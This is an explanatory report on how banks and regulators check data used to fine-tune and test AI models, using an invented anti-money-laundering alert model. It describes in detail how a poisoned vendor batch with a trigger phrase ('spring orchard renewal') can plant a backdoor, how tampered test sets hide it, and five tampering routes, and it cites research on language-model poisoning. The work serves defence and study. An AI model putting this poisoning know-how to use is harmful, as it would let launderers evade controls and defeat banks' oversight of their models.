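# How banks and other regulated firms check the data used to fine-tune and test AI models

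## How data reaches a bank's AI model and where it can be tampered with

Banks and other regulated firms run a growing number of AI models that they did not build. Many are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can then summarise documents, answer questions or sort cases. Few banks could train one from scratch, so a bank that wants one for a particular job normally takes a general model, called the base model, from an outside developer and trains it a little further on examples of that job. Some examples come from the bank's own files, and others from data vendors, public collections and contractors the bank has no dealings with. Anyone who can write or alter these examples can influence what the finished model does.

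*In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that about 92% of EU banks in a sample of 85 used AI as of September 2025. They still mainly used traditional statistical models, which generally learn from a firm's own structured records. So far, financial firms use generative models mainly for internal work, including detecting suspicious transactions.

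### Fine-tuning and evaluation

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model that already works, using pairs of an input and the output the trainer wants. For each pair, the training software computes the probability that the model gives the wanted output, then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its responses) to raise that probability. In symbols, for inputs x₁ … xₙ and wanted outputs y₁ … yₙ, the software looks for weights θ that make the sum of −log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) small. The sum has no term for why somebody chose yᵢ, so an honest judgement, a mistake and a lie all affect the weights in the same way.

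Evaluation data, which is used to test the fine-tuned model, consists of test cases, an answer key and scoring rules. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a design for fraud and money-laundering work that stores several things with each test case: the version of the policy that applies, the required output format, a reference answer where one exists, and tags such as the type of laundering or the language. Test cases have to stay out of the fine-tuning data, or the test partly measures what the model has memorized. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, recommends this separation. Evaluation data can also be tampered with when it is written or stored, or before the bank receives it if it was bought.

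### One bank, one model

This example uses an invented bank in an ordinary situation. Its monitoring software raises an alert whenever a payment matches a fixed rule, and investigators must read the alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes an industry with large volumes of alerts, little time for each, and strict audit of the decisions. Commerzbank responded in March 2026 by adding an AI model from the firm Hawk to its rules-based monitoring, according to CFOtech US's *Commerzbank deploys AI to sharpen money laundering controls* (2026). The invented bank chooses a language model that reads each alert and labels it "escalate" or "close".

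The bank starts from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It can run the model on its own machines, which keeps customer records in-house. Naik and colleagues build on two open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, partly because regulated firms worry about sending data to an outside service. *Models for nothing*, by Mousavizadeh and Ayles, reports that NatWest's chief information officer, Scott Marcar, has described Meta building the bank a set of proprietary models on top of open-source ones.

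For fine-tuning, the bank assembles 100,000 labelled alerts. It takes 60,000 from its investigators' past decisions and buys the other 40,000 from a vendor, because its own files hold few cases of the rarer laundering schemes. In a 2025 industry survey that Crisanto and colleagues cite, 94% of firms picked a lack of labelled data as an obstacle. The bank uses a further 10,000 alerts as test cases, 6,000 from its own files and 4,000 from the same vendor.

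An example in the vendor's batch might start as a fictitious alert written by a freelance former compliance officer or by a program that generates synthetic transactions. In this alert, a café owner deposits cash eleven times in a week, each time just under the reporting threshold, and sends the total abroad. An annotator, often at a different contractor, reads the alert and labels it "escalate". The vendor collects thousands of these examples, removes duplicates, converts everything to one format and uploads the file to a hosting platform, a site from which customers download datasets and models. The bank's pipeline (a chain of programs) downloads the file, converts some fields and mixes the examples with the 60,000 in-house ones. Fine-tuning on this mixture produces a new set of weights. A testing team then runs the 10,000 test cases and reports that the model got, say, 95% of them right,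 and the managers who approve the model may see only that report.

By this point, the example about the café owner survives in the model only as a minute adjustment spread over billions of weights, and nobody can reliably recover it from them. The bank has to rely on two kinds of records, if people kept them. Provenance is the record of who created a dataset, from what sources and how, which here means the author, the annotator and the instructions they worked from. Lineage is the record of how the data moved and changed between its source and its use, including the vendor's reformatting and the bank's conversion of fields. People often use the words interchangeably, but a bank can easily have one without the other. For example, it may have complete lineage from the time of download, while its only record of provenance is the vendor's name on an invoice.

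### Errors, spoiled models and backdoors

Some of the 40,000 labels will be wrong by accident, because annotators get tired or misread an instruction and repeat the same mistake across many labels. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries distinguish the risk of low-quality data from that of a deliberate attack. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

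An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model perform badly. If an attacker reversed the labels on 15,000 alerts, the model would probably sort alerts poorly, and the testers would probably notice. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this "availability poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a trigger, which is a particular word, pattern or situation chosen by the attacker. Suppose that 250 of the vendor's 40,000 examples contain the payment reference "spring orchard renewal". (The phrase is made up and does nothing in any real system.) Each of the 250 describes conduct as plainly suspicious as the café owner's, but is labelled "close". Only the phrase separates them from thousands of similar alerts labelled "escalate", so the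 easiest way for the model to fit them during training is to treat the phrase as a reason to close, and it learns to do so. Given the café owner's alert with the reference "invoice 2207", the finished model outputs "escalate". If the reference is changed to "spring orchard renewal" and every deposit and transfer stays the same, it outputs "close". Customers write their own payment references, so a money launderer who knows the phrase can use it without access to the bank's systems.

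The 250 examples make up one in 400 of the fine-tuning data. If none of the 10,000 test cases contains the phrase, the backdoored model and a clean one can both score 95%. If the attacker had also tampered with the vendor's 4,000 test cases at the same rate as the vendor's fine-tuning examples, one in 160, then 25 test cases would contain the phrase with "close" as the reference answer, and the testers would mark the backdoored model correct for giving that answer.

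Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. If the bank added the trigger phrase to 500 alerts that deserve escalation and the model closed 480 of them, the rate would be 96%. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, report this rate alongside the model's success at its ordinary task, and count an attack as stealthy when both are high. The rate should also be compared with a clean model's, because a clean model will wrongly close some of the 500 alerts too. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, poisoned two classifiers of computer-security alerts so that each dismissed every malicious alert from a user named Alice. One of the two dismissed 71% of those alerts even when fine-tuned on clean data.

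A trigger can be subtler than an odd phrase that a careful reader might spot. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reviews attacks in which a whole scenario or topic sets off the behaviour, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional style of a text as the trigger.

A trigger can also arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes models that learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as always associating cows with grass. If every past alert that mentioned school fees was innocent, the bank's model might learn to close any alert that mentions them, and a launderer could discover this by trial and error. The researchers also found it hard to tell a model with a planted backdoor from a badly trained one. Strange behaviour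 is therefore a reason for the bank to investigate, but it is far from proof that anyone interfered.

### Five routes for tampering

The spring orchard backdoor could get into the bank's model through a malicious author, a compromised vendor, data altered in storage or transit, an insider at the bank, or a base model that already contains it.

The malicious author needs the least equipment. A person who writes or labels alerts for one of the vendor's contractors can slip in the 250 examples in a normal working week. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whose workforce an adversary might infiltrate. The attacker in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* is a third-party supplier who contributes a small part of the data and has no control over the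 model's design or training. The author may also be an outsider. Boisvert and colleagues study training data made by recording an AI agent's actions as it browses the web. Someone who plants instructions on a page that the agent visits can make it act badly, and the recording then goes into the dataset as an example to imitate.

A compromised vendor is a bigger problem, because an intruder in its systems or a dishonest manager can reach all 40,000 examples and the 4,000 test cases. The vendor then delivers the file under its name, with any assurances it usually gives.

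Data can be altered in storage or transit even when everyone who supplied it is honest. After the vendor uploads a clean file, someone with access to the hosting platform or the connection can replace it before the bank downloads it. Some large public datasets are especially exposed because they are lists of web addresses, with the content hosted on other people's sites. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough domains for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

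An insider at the bank can act after all checks on incoming data are finished. Reese and colleagues stress that insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems. An employee who can write to the pipeline could add the 250 examples, edit the answer key or replace the finished weights. Checks on the vendor would not detect these changes, because the vendor's data was fine.

Even if all 110,000 of the bank's alerts are clean, the base model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained in by whoever published the weights or tampered with them before the bank downloaded them. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, this kind of backdoor remained effective after fine-tuning on clean data. It could also affect more than one application. Naik and colleagues run several compliance tasks on a single base model, each with its own small add-on set of weights, so a flaw in the base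 model could affect all of them.

It is uncertain how likely such tampering is. Crisanto and colleagues regard attacks during training as complex and less likely than attacks on models already in use. Reese and colleagues ran their programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is mildly reassuring, but they acknowledge that the detectors struggle with large language models, so an attack could have gone undetected.

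### Three questions about a dataset

A bank needs to find out three things before it can trust the vendor's file, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

1. Who made the data?
2. Has it changed since?
3. Was it malicious from the start?

Provenance records show who made the data only as far down the supply chain as they extend. The bank knows its vendor and the vendor knows its contractor, but the contractor may know the annotator only by a username. Even a full list of names would not show whether those people were honest, though it would give the bank someone to ask when a problem emerged.

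Whether the data has changed is the easiest of the three questions to answer. The vendor can compute a hash of the file, a short value that changes if the file changes, and the bank can compute it again after download. If the two values match, and the bank obtained the vendor's value by a path the attacker did not control, nobody altered the file on the way. However, NCSC-NZ notes that such checks compare data only with its source and miss changes made before publication. A hash would therefore expose a swap on the hosting platform but not the malicious author's 250 examples, which were already in the file when the vendor computed the value.

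Neither a supplier's name nor a matching hash can show whether data was malicious at its origin. A known vendor can deliver an intact file that a contractor's employee poisoned, and an anonymous file that has passed through a dozen hands can be harmless. To find out, somebody has to examine the examples themselves or the behaviour of the model trained on them. The definition of data integrity that the NSA guidance adopts covers both how far data can be trusted given its provenance and lineage, and whether anyone changed it unexpectedly in transit. A supplier could truthfully claim integrity in the second, narrower sense, and a buyer could take it to mean the first. The same three questions apply to the base model, where the bank usually knows the developer's name and can check the download against a published hash, but has little idea what went into the training.

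People who work on the problem hold three broad views of what would give a bank real assurance against tampering. Some think the rules supervisors already apply to banks' models and suppliers cover this risk, provided that banks follow them properly. Others think data should carry a record from creation to use, with a digital signature (a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved a particular file) at each step. A third group argues that rules and records cannot reveal data that was poisoned from the start, so someone must inspect the data and the trained model directly.

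## The view that existing bank supervision covers the risk

On the first view, tampered data is one more way for a model, a computer system or a supplier to fail. Banks already manage these risks under government supervision. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a US trade group for retail banks, told the White House science office that the existing federal framework is well placed to accommodate AI. Supervisors had taken this position earlier. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that officials from four federal agencies said they already had the authority to regulate AI, and that banks are responsible for it even when an outside firm supplies it.

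### The controls a bank already has

Model risk management is a bank's process for documenting, independently checking and monitoring its models. At the invented bank, the team that builds the alert model would record its purpose, the data they used and why they chose it. Validators with no stake in the project would then question those choices and test the model, normally before anyone relied on it. Once the model was running, staff would compare its decisions with what investigators later found. Internal auditors would check that the builders and validators had done their jobs, and the board would be responsible for the whole process.

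Two other departments cover the tampering routes that validators are badly placed to watch. Cybersecurity staff decide who can write to the pipeline and log who did, which makes it harder for an insider to tamper with the data or for someone to swap a file in transit. Supplier-risk staff vet the data vendor before the bank signs a contract and monitor it afterwards. Staff with a budget and a reporting line are therefore already responsible for each of the five routes.

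Much of this work can catch a model's error in closing an alert that deserved escalation, whether the annotator behind the error was tired or bribed. Suppose investigators at the bank re-read a random 2% of the alerts the model closes. If a launderer uses the phrase "spring orchard renewal" to get 50 alerts closed, the chance that at least one of them lands in the sample is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The investigator who reads it can see, without knowing about backdoors, that the model closed a plainly suspicious case. This is probably the best argument for the view. But with only ten such alerts, the chance drops to about 18%, the money has already moved by the time anyone looks, and the investigator may mistake the closure for an ordinary error.

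Another argument is that a separate programme for AI risk might lead the managers who use the alert model to treat its data as someone else's problem. Under the existing arrangement, they are responsible for the model and its failures. Banks also face outside inspectors, which most companies that fine-tune models do not. Quartz (2026) reports that US examiners are applying their existing tools for model risk, suppliers and consumer protection to AI. They ask who at the bank can step in when a system fails, and how the bank would separate itself from a vendor whose system an attacker had compromised. They also check whether vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to the bank's. These subcontractors, called Nth parties, have no contract with the bank, and they include the firm that employs the annotators.

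### US model guidance from 2011 to April 2026

SR 11-7 was the main US text on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. According to Crisanto and colleagues, SR 11-7 called for developers to show that their data suits the model, and to assess the relevance of outside sources and the accuracy and quality of the data they receive. SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but the US Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act, according to an article in the trade newspaper American Banker.

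The three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the document closest to the invented bank's situation, a 2021 statement on how model risk management applies to anti-money-laundering systems.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the central idea of the previous guidance, "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who are independent enough to disagree and have enough standing to get a model changed. Validators should assess the model's design, including the choice of data, and compare its outputs with real-world results. Monitoring continues after launch. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care, such as limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

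How thorough this work should be depends on how much the bank relies on the model and what it uses the model for. The agencies generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. An alert model that helps a bank comply with anti-money-laundering law would deserve close attention for that reason, if the guidance applied to it.

It is doubtful that existing bank supervision covers the risk. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally leave out smaller banks, except those that have unusually many or complex models or go well beyond traditional community banking. A small bank that bought the same 40,000 examples from the same vendor would usually be outside the guidance, even though its model would have the same backdoor.

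A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own), because both are novel and changing fast. A bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for these systems. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers the invented bank's model. Language models are the standard example of generative AI, but this one outputs only "escalate" or "close", and SR 26-2 does not define "generative". A cautious bank would apply the principles anyway, but a less cautious one could reasonably argue that it need not. The older monitoring rules that raise the alerts may also fall outside the guidance, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules that are not based on statistical theory.

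Even a large bank with a conventional model faces no direct penalty for ignoring the guidance, since the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC and the FDIC have since redefined unsafe or unsound practices in a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the rule changes what federal examiners need to bring enforcement actions, but does not change the standard of prudent risk management or the examiners' discretion over ratings.

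The vendor section of SR 26-2 bears most directly on purchased data, because it covers data as well as complete models. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods as proprietary, but say the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding how a vendor's model was designed and what data its developers used, monitoring its results, and documenting and justifying any customization. Fine-tuning a downloaded base model is customization. A validator who followed the section would want to know where the vendor's 40,000 labels came from, but the section gives no method for checking the answer.

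The critic in American Banker objects that the agencies excluded generative AI without replacing the old expectation. Examiners will still want to hear how a bank tests and challenges such models, so the bank needs an answer, even though it may choose what that answer is. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", particularly on generative and agentic AI. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that in May the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said regulators were also updating and simplifying their guidance on third-party risk.

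### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026; Bulletin 2026-54) introduces the framework as support for examiners who evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC uses this term for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", rather than for machines that surpass people. Its footnote on the term cites a recent executive order for the change. The agency used AI to help prepare the framework, and a human reviewed and approved it.

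The OCC's November framework is for examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which creates no enforceable standard. The framework covers a national bank's fine-tuned language model but places no expectations on the bank, and the April guidance excludes the model altogether. The bank must still meet its general obligations, including running a safe and sound business and following information security rules, but none of these is specific to training data.

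Of the framework's sixteen components, the one on data governance comes closest to addressing where data came from. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes it, data governance "may address" quality, lineage, representativeness, access, retention and use throughout a system's life. A bank may consider both the data it puts into a system and the data generated by using it, such as prompts, outputs, logs, feedback and synthetic examples. At the invented bank, the generated data would include investigators' corrections if the bank used them for later fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the framework, provenance is something a bank might record in its inventory of AI systems and weigh when it rates their risk. The cybersecurity component also covers the integrity of data and models.

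The OCC treats vendor risk as a separate component and groups it with testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance", which covers evidence that controls continue to work. Under the model risk component, the scope, frequency and independence of a bank's checks may vary with how much it relies on outside models or on models that a supplier keeps updating.

The framework's monitoring component applies well to backdoors. Morrison Foerster describes monitoring that may cover rare events capable of causing material harm, as well as average performance. A trigger phrase that appears in a handful of alerts a year is such an event. An examiner concerned about backdoors could use the component to question the bank about how it looks for rare failures, and a report of 95% accuracy would not be an adequate answer. But because the framework is not about backdoors, an examiner who doesn't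 already have that concern could review the same component without asking.

The OCC also suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, its authority and the degree of human oversight, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. The alert model would be rated riskier if it closed alerts by itself than if it only made recommendations to an investigator who read every case. This distinction is useful against tampering because a backdoor does far less damage when a person still reads the alert.

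### Rules in Europe and Asia

The EU has the most explicit legal text on data poisoning. Article 15 of its AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, uses the term and requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. It also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which would include a backdoored base model. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers' data governance must also cover the data's origin.

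These duties cover only some uses and have not yet taken effect. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Sorting money-laundering alerts inside a bank is not on the list, so the invented bank's model would probably fall outside both articles, even though they would cover a credit-scoring model built from equally doubtful data. The duties for credit scoring will start on December 2, 2027, after a postponement described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues report that the technical standards meant to support the Act are due by the end of 2027.

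The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which already applies to banks, governs how financial firms withstand failures of their computer systems and technology suppliers. Authorities have designated 19 suppliers as critical under DORA, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A small firm that sells labelled alerts is unlikely to receive that designation. DORA defines technology services as digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis, so a single purchase of a data file may not count.

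The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its principles for model risk in a 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23. When a bank classifies a model that relies on interconnected or unconventional data, it should account for the added complexity and uncertainty. The classification then determines how much validation the model gets. The board keeps ultimate responsibility and generally delegates the work to senior managers. A forum convened by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority also advised firms to create templates for recording how and where data was produced and how it moves through the organization. Such a template would cover both provenance and lineage if the bank and its vendor filled it in honestly.

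Singapore has taken a broader approach than the US. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect on October 7, 2027, and the requirements on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. Firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

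Techgoondu (2025) reported that MAS's consultation paper listed data poisoning among the risks of generative models. In the draft, MAS expected firms to judge whether data was relevant, accurate, complete and recent enough for its use, and to check it regularly for anomalies, drift and bias. A check for anomalies might detect 250 examples that share an odd payment reference if it looks for unusual phrases in the text as well as missing fields and strange amounts.

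China requires banks to check the origin of purchased data more directly than most of the texts above do. Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2024 rule that requires banks and insurers to verify that external data sources are authentic and legal, and to evaluate each provider's security safeguards and risk profile. However, data from an authentic source can still include the work of a dishonest annotator.

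### Where authorities agree, and how far they address poisoning

Crisanto and colleagues compared published guidance from China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US and found that expectations for AI data are not yet fully consistent but show early signs of converging on privacy, quality, security and governance. Poisoning falls under security, which most authorities handle through their existing rules on data, models, cybersecurity and suppliers. Several have begun to prioritize threats from the misuse of generative AI, including poisoning, deepfakes, phishing and data leaks.

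The measures that supervisors describe in detail mostly concern leaks. Banks should stop confidential information from leaving the firm and report breaches promptly, within 72 hours in New York. MAS recommends that staff remove sensitive details before they use public AI tools. These measures keep the bank's data from outsiders. To prevent poisoning, a bank has to guard against data that outsiders supply, and the review offers much less on that. The European Banking Authority described poisoning attacks in 2020 and advised firms to keep up with research on attacks and defences. China's central bank does expect firms to protect the integrity and authenticity of important data throughout its life cycle, which would help against a swapped file.

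The authors do not consider the existing rules complete. They call policy responses "often piecemeal" because guidance tends to cover either model risk or general data management, and neither is necessarily tailored to AI. They suggest that supervisors strengthen their expectations on suppliers, with closer vetting, contractual safeguards and more transparency about data lineage. Over time, they would like a single coherent framework for AI data in finance. This is a significant reservation from an institute that works for supervisors, but the authors do not propose replacing the existing rules.

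### Rules for error and rules for attack

Critics can accept these points and still object that model risk rules were built to catch mistakes. SR 26-2 covers poor assumptions, weak data, declining performance and use of a model beyond its purpose, but it does not mention attackers or deliberate tampering. A reasonable range of tests has a fair chance of exposing an honest mistake, because nobody designed the mistake to avoid them, but an attacker can plan around the tests and change only behaviour they do not cover. A bank's good record of finding errors is therefore weak evidence that it would find a backdoor.

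Checking important models more thoroughly makes sense as a protection against accidents, because the bank puts the most effort where a failure would do the most harm. It works less well against an attacker, who can look for a model that the bank rated as minor and checked lightly.

A check can also be missed because no department is responsible for it. If the vendor's file contained the 250 examples, the cybersecurity team would see an intact file from an approved source, the supplier-risk team would see a vendor with complete paperwork, and the validators would see a model that scored 95%. All three could do their jobs properly and approve the model, because nobody had the job of checking whether someone chose the labels in bad faith. The piecemeal guidance that Crisanto and colleagues describe makes this outcome more likely.

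Supervisors reply that flexible principles can adapt to a new threat faster than detailed rules can. In her May speech, according to ABA Banking Journal, Bowman said that any supervisory response must accommodate the rapid evolution of AI, and that regulators should keep asking whether their guidance is "fit for the future". The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. This argument has some merit. A rule requiring banks to search their data for rare words would not have stopped the attacks described earlier in which the trigger is a topic or an emotional style. Detailed legislation can also be slow to take effect. The AI Act's explicit duty on poisoning will not bind a credit-scoring model until late 2027.

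Flexibility only helps if someone uses it, though. US agencies excluded generative AI from their guidance in April and had a framework for examiners by November, which is quick for regulators. But neither document requires a bank to look for poisoned data, and an examiner can follow both without ever raising the subject. The second American Banker article on the exclusion argues that AI is moving faster than validation frameworks were designed to handle, but even it concludes that banks should build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote" and that the first principles of governance still apply.

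A bank that took this advice could include a simulated attack in its effective challenge without waiting for a new rule. For example, a validator could add 250 poisoned examples to a copy of the fine-tuning data, train a test model on it, and see whether colleagues who did not know about the exercise noticed anything wrong. If they approved the model, the bank would learn that its review can miss poisoned data. The exercise would not show whether the vendor's original file was clean. To check that, the validators would need to know how the vendor produced its examples, which SR 26-2 acknowledges a vendor may decline to share.

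## What vendors declare about their data and what a bank can verify

SR 26-2's section on vendors gives a bank no way to check a supplier's account of its data, so supplier-risk staff usually start by getting that account in writing. A vendor attestation is a supplier's formal statement about its data or controls, with or without an outside auditor's opinion. Before the invented bank bought its 40,000 alerts, it might have gathered several attestations, along with contract rights it could use if they proved false.

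| Step | Who makes the statement | What that person relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A sales or compliance employee of the vendor | Company policies and colleagues' answers |
| Dataset documentation | The vendor's data team | Production records and contractors' reports |
| Contract warranty | An officer of the vendor, with a lawyer's advice | Often the questionnaire answers |
| Outside audit | An accounting firm or certification body | Documents, interviews and samples of controls at work |
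| Right to inspect | The bank's own staff | The vendor's records and the examples themselves |
| Incident notice | The vendor's security team | Whatever it has detected |
| Liability clause | Lawyers for both sides, who agree who pays | No evidence about the data |

Normally, only the vendor's data team and the bank's inspectors open the dataset. The officer who signs the warranty may never have read an alert. One employee's answer can end up in the questionnaire, the documentation and the warranty, so a bank learns very little from finding that all three agree.

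### Questionnaires and dataset documentation

The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) explains a spreadsheet for questioning vendors of generative AI. It was published by FS-ISAC, a membership body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. Bank staff first rate the purchase from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as how closely the product will be tied into the business and whether it will use confidential data. The highest rating determines how many questions the vendor gets. The invented bank would probably send the longest version, because its alert model supports a legal duty. That version includes basic questions about the underlying model and the vendor's own chain of suppliers, and adds questions on change management, logs and audits.

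The vendor chooses its answers from set options. FS-ISAC leaves each bank to turn the answers into a risk rating, and it describes the final report as a point-in-time record that needs periodic updating. The guide is also for buyers of AI products. It has a category on model training and validation, but a firm that sells a file of labelled alerts has no model to describe.

FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025) is more direct about purchased data, which it says "has an unknown lineage prior to acquisition". For example, a supplier might use a language model to help write a report without the buyer knowing. But the paper's advice on vendors covers only how they store and use the personal data of a bank's customers. This helps prevent leaks but does not address altered labels.

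Almost any vendor will say yes if a bank asks, "Do you protect your training data from poisoning?" P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chains, has a better question under *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*: "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?" To answer it, the vendor has to describe a process, and the bank can then ask for the records that process should have produced.

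Dataset documentation is usually more informative than a questionnaire because it describes a particular file. For the 40,000 alerts, it could include the annotators' instructions, the number of people who wrote and labelled examples, how often two annotators disagreed, and what the vendor removed. The *FCCI Technology Operationalisation Guidelines* (2025), from the trade finance association ITFA, include a sample "Vendor Documentation Card" for technology suppliers. ITFA sees a widening gap between what vendors and financial institutions know, and says that intellectual property concerns make it worse.

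The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies from several industries, has tried to standardize dataset documentation. The first full version of its data provenance standards, from 2024, has three groups of fields. The "source" fields identify the dataset and its issuer. The "provenance" fields record any earlier datasets the supplier drew on, where and when the data originated, and the method that produced it. The "use" fields cover privacy, licences and intended purpose. From the completed fields, the invented bank could learn that some alerts were synthetic, or that the vendor had bought part of the batch from another firm. But the supplier fills in the fields itself, and a truthful entry about how people labelled the alerts would be the same whether or not the batch contained the 250 "spring orchard renewal" examples.

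### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors test

A SOC 2 report is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because an outside accounting firm examines the vendor's controls and gives an opinion on them. The vendor's managers first describe their system and assert that its controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

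The auditor might list 40 people who left the vendor during the year and check when each lost access to the labelling platform. If six of them could still log in weeks later, the auditor reports an exception, and the bank learns that former staff could have changed labels. This is evidence about two of the tampering routes, the compromised vendor and data altered in storage. However, the auditor does not have to read an alert and decide whether "close" was the right label. The criteria for processing integrity come closest to requiring this, because they cover whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, but a platform that stores a dishonest label exactly as the annotator entered it has still processed it accurately.

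A bank also needs to check the audit report's scope and dates. Under the "carve-out" method, a vendor can leave out the controls of a subcontractor, such as the firm that employs the annotators. If the audit period ended in June and the annotators worked in September, the auditor did not test the controls in place while they produced the data.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. A certification body audits the organization, normally on a three-year cycle with yearly checks. An annex lists controls on how the organization acquires data, judges its quality and records its provenance. The organization can omit a control if it justifies doing so in its "statement of applicability", so a bank should ask for that document as well as the certificate.

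An ISO auditor can confirm that the vendor has a process for recording provenance and examine cases where staff followed it. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular dataset. The standard also contains little about attacks. *Development-time threats*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, notes that one section of the standard "briefly mentions" security risks to data during development.

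Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the content of a training dataset, but audits could be broader. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* calls for independent assessments at least once a year and includes checks on data provenance and adversarial threats. To get an outside opinion on the labels themselves, a bank would have to commission separate work in which experts relabel a sample without seeing the original labels.

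### Frameworks written for financial firms

FINOS, a foundation in which financial firms develop open-source software and standards, addresses the bank's problem more directly. Version 3 of its *AI Governance Framework*, dated October 26, 2026, catalogues risks and countermeasures for generative AI and cross-references them to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and other texts. A separate control still in development, *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*, is meant to keep malicious content out of training and fine-tuning data. It requires firms to explicitly approve the source of any training data and document the data's provenance, and it prohibits using data from unvetted sources in production.

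How much protection this gives depends on what the bank counts as a source. If it counts only the vendor, one approval form and an invoice may be enough, but if it counts every contractor, it has to find out who the contractors are.

The largest of these efforts is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk. The U.S. Treasury announced it in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* dates the release to February 19, 2026. More than 100 financial institutions took part. The framework is voluntary, and its developers also intended it for third-party providers (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

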